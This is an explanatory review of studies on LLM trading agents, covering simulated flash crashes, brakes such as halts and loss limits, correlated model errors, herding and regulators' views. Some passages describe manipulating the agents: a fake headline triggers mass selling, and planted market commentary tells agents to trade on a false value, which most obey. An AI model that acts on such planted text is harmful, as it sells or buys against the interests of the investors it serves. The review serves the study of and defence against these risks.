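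Value traders provide the negative feedback. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell 80 a second for every dollar it is above. If someone sells steadily at s shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy just as fast, which happens at s/80 dollars below $100. By this calculation, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%.

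Each LLM agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds. TradingAgents, an open-source design in which several model roles discuss each trade, took that long to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. The agents start their cycles at different times. In the main runs, instead of calling a model, the simulation looks up how often the model sold or bought in a similar situation and chooses at random with that probability.

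Wang and Saxena applied three shocks, ten minutes into the hour:

- **Fake headline:** The report of an SEC investigation reaches 14 out of 15 agents on average.
- **Sell program:** Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.
- **Outside crash:** Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which produces a fall about as deep as the one in 2010.

The table gives the deepest fall below $100, averaged over 50 runs.

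| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sell program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Outside crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

### The fake headline

Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, all three models produced a flash crash in every run. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes, until the first orders arrived, and then fell to about $91. It recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. With 400 agents, the agents' owners ended the hour 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

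This crash can happen without feedback between the agents. Luna agents never sell on price alone, yet they caused as deep a fall as the other agents did. All the agents respond to the same headline, and their sell orders arrive faster than the value traders can buy.

The price rule shows how many agents that takes. The headline leads 400 agents to sell about 112,000 shares over 240 seconds, or 467 a second, which should lower the price by 5.8% on average. The price fell further than that, probably because the shares arrive in blocks of 300. One block lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by 60 cents at the highest price impact, so a few blocks that happen to arrive together can push the price well below the average.

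Two of Wang and Saxena's variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, the average rate of selling should lower the price by only 2.9%. These 200 agents never crashed the market when each split its sale into four smaller orders, or when the price impact stayed constant. In both variations, however, 400 agents crashed it in every run, because their average rate of selling is enough to cause a crash by itself.

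### Agents that sell because the price is falling

In the other two shocks, the model's decisions do create a feedback loop. The price falls, DeepSeek's agents see losses on their holdings and sell, and the price falls further. The sell program became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 of these agents and in 94% of runs with 300. In the outside crash, the fall deepened from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents and to 23.7% with 800.

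Gemini's agents weakened the loop by buying some of the shares that others sold, so more of them were needed for a similar effect. The sell program became a flash crash in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800. Luna's agents did not respond to the price and had no effect on either shock.

These results do not require an attacker or false information. Selling a losing position during a fall may be a sensible rule for one investor. But if several hundred agents follow it in the same stock within a few minutes, their selling lowers the price most of them get. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their owners' shares at least 5% below what the shares were worth.

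### Faster decisions and staggered cycles

Speeding up the agents so that they could sell before the fall or respond to the recovery made the simulated crash much worse. In any loop with positive feedback, a shorter delay lets the deviation grow faster.

Most of the effect comes from the price rule. If 400 agents all sell within one decision cycle, a shorter cycle means they sell the same 120,000 shares in less time. The estimate in the table adds the resulting price fall to the 9.2% fall that the outside crash causes without agents.

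| Decision cycle | Shares sold per second | Estimated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 | 22% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 34% | 35.9% |

The selling becomes four times as fast, but the value traders' response stays the same. With faster agents, the mild sell program also led to a fall of 24.2%, compared with 6.6% at 240 seconds in the same set of runs.

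Spreading the orders out makes crashes less frequent and less severe. In one variation, each agent had its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, and the outside crash reached 13.3% instead of 17.3%. If 112,000 shares arrive evenly over ten minutes instead of four, the rate drops from 467 a second to 187, and the average fall in price drops from 5.8% to 2.3%. Jitter has the same benefit for clients that retry.

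Part of the improvement may come from slower agents rather than from the variety in their cycles. Cycles of 60 to 600 seconds last 330 seconds on average, compared with 240 seconds in the main runs. Varied cycles also raise the number of agents needed for a crash but do not rule one out. With 600 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

### Halts, limits and exchange pauses

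Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards against the same shocks. The simulated exchange pauses trading under the Limit Up-Limit Down rule. For large stocks, the rule sets a price band 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

The other brakes apply only to the agents and work without calling a model:

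- **Automatic halt:** If the price falls unusually far within a minute, the agents can't place new orders for ten minutes. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's movement in a calm minute.
- **Position and loss limits:** No agent can hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost more than 3% has to stop trading. It keeps its shares.
- **Second source:** An agent can act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

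The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Brake | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

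After the headline, the exchange pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders take four minutes to arrive, and the average that defines the band falls with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is just under $92, so the price can lose 8% without touching the edge.

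The outside crash is faster, and it triggered the pause about twice per run. But a pause stops buyers as well as sellers, and the agents' orders wait in a queue until trading resumes. The automatic halt stops only the agents, so the value traders can keep buying, which helps explain why the halt worked so much better than the pause.

A halt that is triggered this early is also triggered by harmless movements. Under the price rule, its threshold is a fall of roughly 16 cents in a minute, and one agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. In an hour without any shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the limits, the halt with the higher threshold still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

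The loss limit ends the feedback in the outside crash because agents stop trading before their sales can deepen the fall. It is less effective in the headline runs because the agents sell before any of them has lost money. Six percent of the headline runs with 400 agents still crashed.

Checking a second source completely prevents the headline crash if the check works, but it has no effect on agents that respond to prices. The check can fail, for example if the second news site copies the first. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

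A halt could trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without the halt and the limits, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held their shares. With them, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

In all of these results, every agent had the brake. If only half of 400 agents had it, the other 200 could probably still crash the market, because 200 agents without a brake crashed it in 92% of runs.

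### Why stop-loss orders made the crash worse

Many investors would expect a loss limit to sell the position instead of freezing it. When Wang and Saxena tested a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

Each sale lowers the price and pushes more agents past their stop-loss thresholds, so they sell too. Stop-loss orders don't wait for the 240-second cycle that governs the agents' usual decisions. If 400 agents sold 120,000 shares before the value traders could respond, the price would fall by $48 even at the price impact of a calm market. The automatic halt didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the halt switched on, the market still collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash.

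A stop-loss order meant to limit an investor's loss to 3% guarantees that the investor will sell, but not that anyone will buy at that price. For the same reason, some retail investors' stop-loss orders executed at a fraction of the earlier price in 2010. CME Group's safeguard checks for chains of stop-loss orders before they execute, so it would be more relevant here than Limit Up-Limit Down. The simulation did not include a similar safeguard.

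### How far the simulation can be trusted

The main runs use recorded probabilities instead of live decisions. As a check, Wang and Saxena had GPT-5.6 Luna make each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400 agents, the same counts as with the recorded probabilities.

The check supports the result for the headline shock but not for the other two. Luna doesn't sell on price changes alone, so its agents barely react to each other's sales. A live test with DeepSeek during the outside crash would have been more informative, because feedback between the agents matters most there.

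The probabilities for price changes are also less certain, because each comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents in the outside crash was fairly stable, ranging from 15.8% to 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

The models chose to sell their whole positions, although the prompt asked for one order and offered no way to sell gradually. Splitting each sale into four orders reduced the fall in the outside crash from 17.3% to 11.2%. Agents that use a broker's tools to sell gradually would therefore do less damage. With fewer than about 340 of these agents, a headline might not cause a crash at all, since 340 is the number at which the average rate of selling alone lowers the price by 5%.

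The market is thin. Selling about $12 million of stock in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is more typical of a rarely traded stock than of a large company's. The number of agents needed for a headline crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth, and 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep in every run. Agents had little effect on the mild sell program in a deeper market.

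The value traders always know what the stock is worth, respond within a second and never run out of money, which makes the simulated market safer than a real one. In the 2010 flash crash, nearly all the buy orders disappeared. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, the outside crash reached 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 of them. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) models the withdrawal of orders directly. Its simulated market makers cancel their orders once volatility passes a threshold, and this is the main way price falls grow. The LLM in that study only suggested settings for the traders beforehand and made no trades.

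The experiment used small models, which is a reasonable choice because cost matters to retail investors. A stronger model might ask for confirmation more often, as Luna did with two of the hoaxes. It might also be just as willing to sell after a credible report.

**Simplified agents.** The simulated agents have no memory and can't look anything up. They all hold the same stock and react only to its price, one headline and their own profit or loss. Giving the agents holdings of different sizes hardly changed the results, but giving them five different investor personalities had a larger effect. With 200 DeepSeek agents, only 4% of headline runs crashed, because the long-term investors held their shares, but with 400 agents, all of them did. The personalities also turned some of Luna's agents into trend followers, and the sell program then caused a flash crash in every run with 400 agents,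 whereas it had caused none before.

### How many investors use trading agents

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and by September 29 agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). That averages about 200 uses a day for each of its roughly 150,000 agentic accounts. Robinhood doesn't report how many of these uses are trades, and most may be requests for prices or other data. The average may also reflect a few very active agents and many idle accounts.

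The 1,500 agents that crashed the deeper market would be about 1% of these accounts. They would all have to hold the same stock and make the same decision within a few minutes, which is more likely for a popular stock.

The number of trading agents may soon grow. In September, Robinhood announced agents built into its app that customers can set up without technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that millions of users will be able to choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-Luna is free to use until the end of the year, which could lead many customers to choose the same model. Customers can also subscribe to data feeds, including one that detects stocks that are becoming popular on social media.

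Robinhood limits each agent to the money in its own account, and by default the customer has to approve each trade. The simulation has no approval step, which would slow the orders and spread them out, because people respond at different speeds. Some customers would also refuse to sell. But customers can switch approval off, and Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent carry out a standing instruction repeatedly, even overnight.

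Robinhood also plans to offer weekend trading in some stocks, if regulators allow it. Fewer people usually trade outside normal hours, so a weekend market would be more like the thin one in the simulation.

### What trading rules require

Regulations already require limits outside the trading program. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade with algorithms to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

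The SEC first enforced its market access rule after a failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight's order-routing program sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, because old code had become active again on one server. The firm lost more than $460 million. This feedback loop ran on ordinary code, and a limit outside that code could have stopped it early.

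The rules are less suited to the simulated crashes. An agent that sells 300 shares its owner already holds places an order worth about $30,000 and doesn't need credit, so the order would pass an ordinary limit. The harm comes from hundreds of such orders together, and the agents may belong to customers of different brokers. A kill function could stop them, but a person or program would have to decide to use it within about four minutes, before all the orders have arrived.

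Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. A broker could add such a halt for all the agents it serves. It could also limit those agents' combined sales of a stock each minute, relative to the stock's normal trading volume. This would restrict the selling that causes the price to fall, while investors could still sell by hand at any time.

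## Markets where many agents make the same error

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline crashed the market because nearly all the agents responded by selling. If the agents had erred independently, some would have bought while others sold, and many of their orders would have cancelled out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much error remains when agents' mistakes are partly alike, and tests the idea with LLM traders.

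### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose a stock has a true value F and a price S. Each agent's order is

order = λ × (F − S) + r

The first part corrects mispricing, and λ is its gain. The remainder, r, covers everything else that affects the order, such as a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. The price moves by the average of all N orders, so each move includes the average remainder.

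Let σ² be the variance of each agent's remainder, which is its average squared distance from its mean. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' remainders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum is the total of every agent's variance and every pair's covariance. Here that means N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the total by N²:

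variance of the average remainder = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their individual errors cancel. The second term stays the same because each new agent adds a covariance with every existing agent, so the number of covariances grows about as fast as the N² that divides them.

Ross and colleagues measured a variance (σ²) of 0.021 for a single agent's error and a covariance of 0.010 between two agents' errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With this correlation, the average error of 100 agents has a variance of 0.011/100 + 0.010, or about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent. The average error is therefore typically about seven times as large, since its typical size is the square root of its variance. Adding more agents can't bring the variance below 0.010, which is about what two independent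 agents would give.

Stronger correction doesn't remove the shared error either. If there is no delay and the remainders are unrelated from one step to the next, a total gain of k gives the price a long-run error variance of

variance of the average remainder / (k(2 − k))

This is smallest at a gain of 1, where it equals the variance of the average remainder.

### Three experiments

The first experiment measured how alike the models are. Seven LLMs from four providers each responded to 64 market scenarios that varied in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, fitted a straight line to each model's orders against the mispricing, and kept the part that the line did not explain. They compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Ability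 and shared provider together explained 47.5% of the variation in similarity between pairs with one measure of ability and 58% with another. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

The second experiment simulated 100 rounds of trading in one stock, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each LLM agent received a noisy estimate of that value. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, which buy and sell at random. Ross and colleagues replaced a growing share of the noise traders with agents that all used the same model, and ran each setting five times. The tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as the agents' share rose. The table gives the results when agents had replaced all the noise traders.

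| Model | Gain (shares ordered per dollar of mispricing) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The third experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round, with three runs per setting. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every order pushed the price toward the true value. In the other version, all eight comments claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. With no noise traders left, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

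### How much the experiments prove

The third result partly measures whether agents obey the text they are given. A simple program would also push the price toward $75 if someone told it to use $75 instead of $100. The low accuracy fits this explanation, because once the price has reached the false value, agents buy and sell around it in similar numbers, and only the purchases move the price toward the true value. The researchers could have separated shared reasoning from obedience by testing comments that disagreed with each other, or comments that gave bad news without saying which value to use.

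Obedience is still a weakness in an agent that reads market news. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people accepted a preselected option about 88% of the time, and language models did so even more often. Agents can also make the same mistake without an explicit instruction, since Wang and Saxena's headline gave none.

The second experiment is an easy test because noise traders ignore the stock's value. Any rule that used the same estimate would have improved the tracking. The simulated market maker also keeps quoting the same 0.5% spread even when the price is falling, unlike many buyers in 2010.

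The 21 pairs in the first experiment are drawn from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would. The remainders also include more than error, because Ross and colleagues removed only the response to mispricing. If every model sensibly buys more when analysts are optimistic, that shared response raises the measured correlation.

Averaging five answers raises the correlation further by removing some of the randomness in each model's decisions. Individual agents would therefore have a correlation below 0.48. Their shared variance would still be 0.010, because independent randomness doesn't add to covariance.

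For the same reason, a higher correlation doesn't prove that better models create more risk. Suppose a group of models has a shared variance of 0.010 and an individual variance of 0.030, which gives a correlation of 0.25. If better models have an individual variance of only 0.010, the correlation doubles to 0.5 but the shared error is no larger. Ross and colleagues report how the correlation changes with ability, but not how σ² changes.

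### Does mixing models help?

Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated errors, but their evidence is thin. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each provider, and any seven of them include only three pairs that share a provider. Comparing those three pairs with the 18 from different providers could easily miss a real difference.

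Their own figures suggest that mixing helps up to a point. The shared variance of 0.010 is what *different* models have in common. Agents that use the same model share nearly all of its systematic errors, so adding more of them would leave the variance close to 0.021. If equal numbers of agents use each of several models, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Number of different models | Variance of the average remainder |
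|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 |
| 4 | 0.0128 |
| 7 | 0.0116 |
| No limit | 0.0100 |

Using two models already achieves half of the possible reduction. The rest of the shared error comes from influences that affect every model, including the information the agents read. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song) tested the effect of shared information on past cryptocurrency prices, with agents that did not communicate. As the share of documents the agents had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the same formula, a very large group would be equivalent to 25 independent agents at the lower correlation and about 2.4 at the higher one. Giving agents different news feeds could therefore reduce errors that would remain if only their models differed. Staggering the agents'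 decisions made crashes less frequent in Wang and Saxena's work, but it only spreads a shared error over time.

LLMs' errors are also strongly correlated in forecasting tests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents using the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

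Part of that second figure comes from how the study measures errors. It subtracts the outcome from each forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two forecasters give probabilities that vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated to the outcome or to each other. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on the choice of models and questions. Identical wrong answers are better evidence that models make the same errors, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers gave them more often than chance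 would predict.

The formula also assumes that an agent behaves the same way whoever else is in the market. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), LLM agents traded a stock worth 14 units. The price was typically about 10 units away from that value when every agent used GPT-4o mini, and almost exactly 14 when every agent used DeepSeek V3. A market split evenly between the two models kept the price much closer to 14 than GPT-4o mini alone did, but some other pairings did about as badly as the worse of their two models alone.

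One possible reason is that agents adapt to each other. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues ran the same kind of forecasting market as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in which higher forecasts raise the price. In mixed groups drawn from 15 models, prices in the same setup sometimes settled at the true value and sometimes formed repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents formed bubbles in groups of their own kind. Advanced models that normally forecast the true value began to follow trends when grouped with trend followers, which could raise their own profits but also made prices more volatile.

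Adding conventional software may be more reliable. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of LLM agents for managing investments, recommends combining several base models with fixed optimization programs whose behavior doesn't depend on a language model. A fixed program can still repeat an LLM's error if the LLM supplies its inputs.

### Do LLM traders copy each other?

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. In the best comparison with people, LLMs herded less. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see earlier trades. In two versions of the game, LLMs followed their own signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared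 with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The LLMs ignored their signals in favor of the trading history in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the trend.

Whether the LLMs act independently depends on the prompt. In one version of the game, copying others is sometimes the most profitable choice. The LLMs never copied by default, but they did in 47% of decisions when the prompt stated the conditions under which copying was optimal. A firm might cause the same change by tuning its agents for profit. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also old by current standards.

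Other experiments give mixed results:

- *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM markets usually stayed near the true value and rarely produced the bubbles that human groups do. But the agents' final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests that their strategies were more alike.
- Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Identical LLMs with identical instructions often disagreed when the fund's condition was uncertain, and none withdrew when it was strong. Q-learning programs, a conventional type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, all withdrew even from a strong fund. Staying had sometimes cost them everything during training, so they learned to avoid it.
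- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found far more copying than among people in a recommendation task. Seeing others' recommendations shifted LLMs' choices four to nine times as far, by the study's measure, as download counts had shifted people's choices in an earlier music experiment. The two tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. In a market, copying also becomes more expensive as the price rises.

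Agents can make the same error without herding. Hansen and Lee gave their traders different private signals, so their experiment measured copying. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which can produce a common error even if no agent can see the others. Hansen and Lee also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong when red marked the good signal and green the bad one, so agents using that model would all have made the mistake independently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

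### What central banks and regulators say

Officials generally regard correlated AI trading as a plausible future risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* noted little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading decisions. One reason was that firms considered it too unpredictable. The committee expected the risk to grow and asked for more work on agents in financial markets.

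That assessment was about financial firms and came two months before Robinhood let retail customers connect their own agents, so it is weak evidence about the kind of trader Wang and Saxena simulated.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A report published by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) proposes stronger circuit breakers and changes to capital and liquidity requirements. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) writes that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He wants supervisors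 to find out which firms depend on the same models.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. They work out mathematically what follows if agents share a source of failure, but their numbers are illustrative and do not show how large the risk is.

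*Project Logos* (2026) may provide evidence on the size of the risk. The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market for the project. They plan to compare LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike.

A list of the models firms use would be only a rough guide to correlated errors, since models from different providers can make the same mistakes. Supervisors could also send the same test scenarios to many firms' agents and compare the orders they place. Live trading data would be harder to interpret because nobody knows a stock's true value. If hundreds of agents sell at once, they may be making a shared mistake or responding correctly to bad news.
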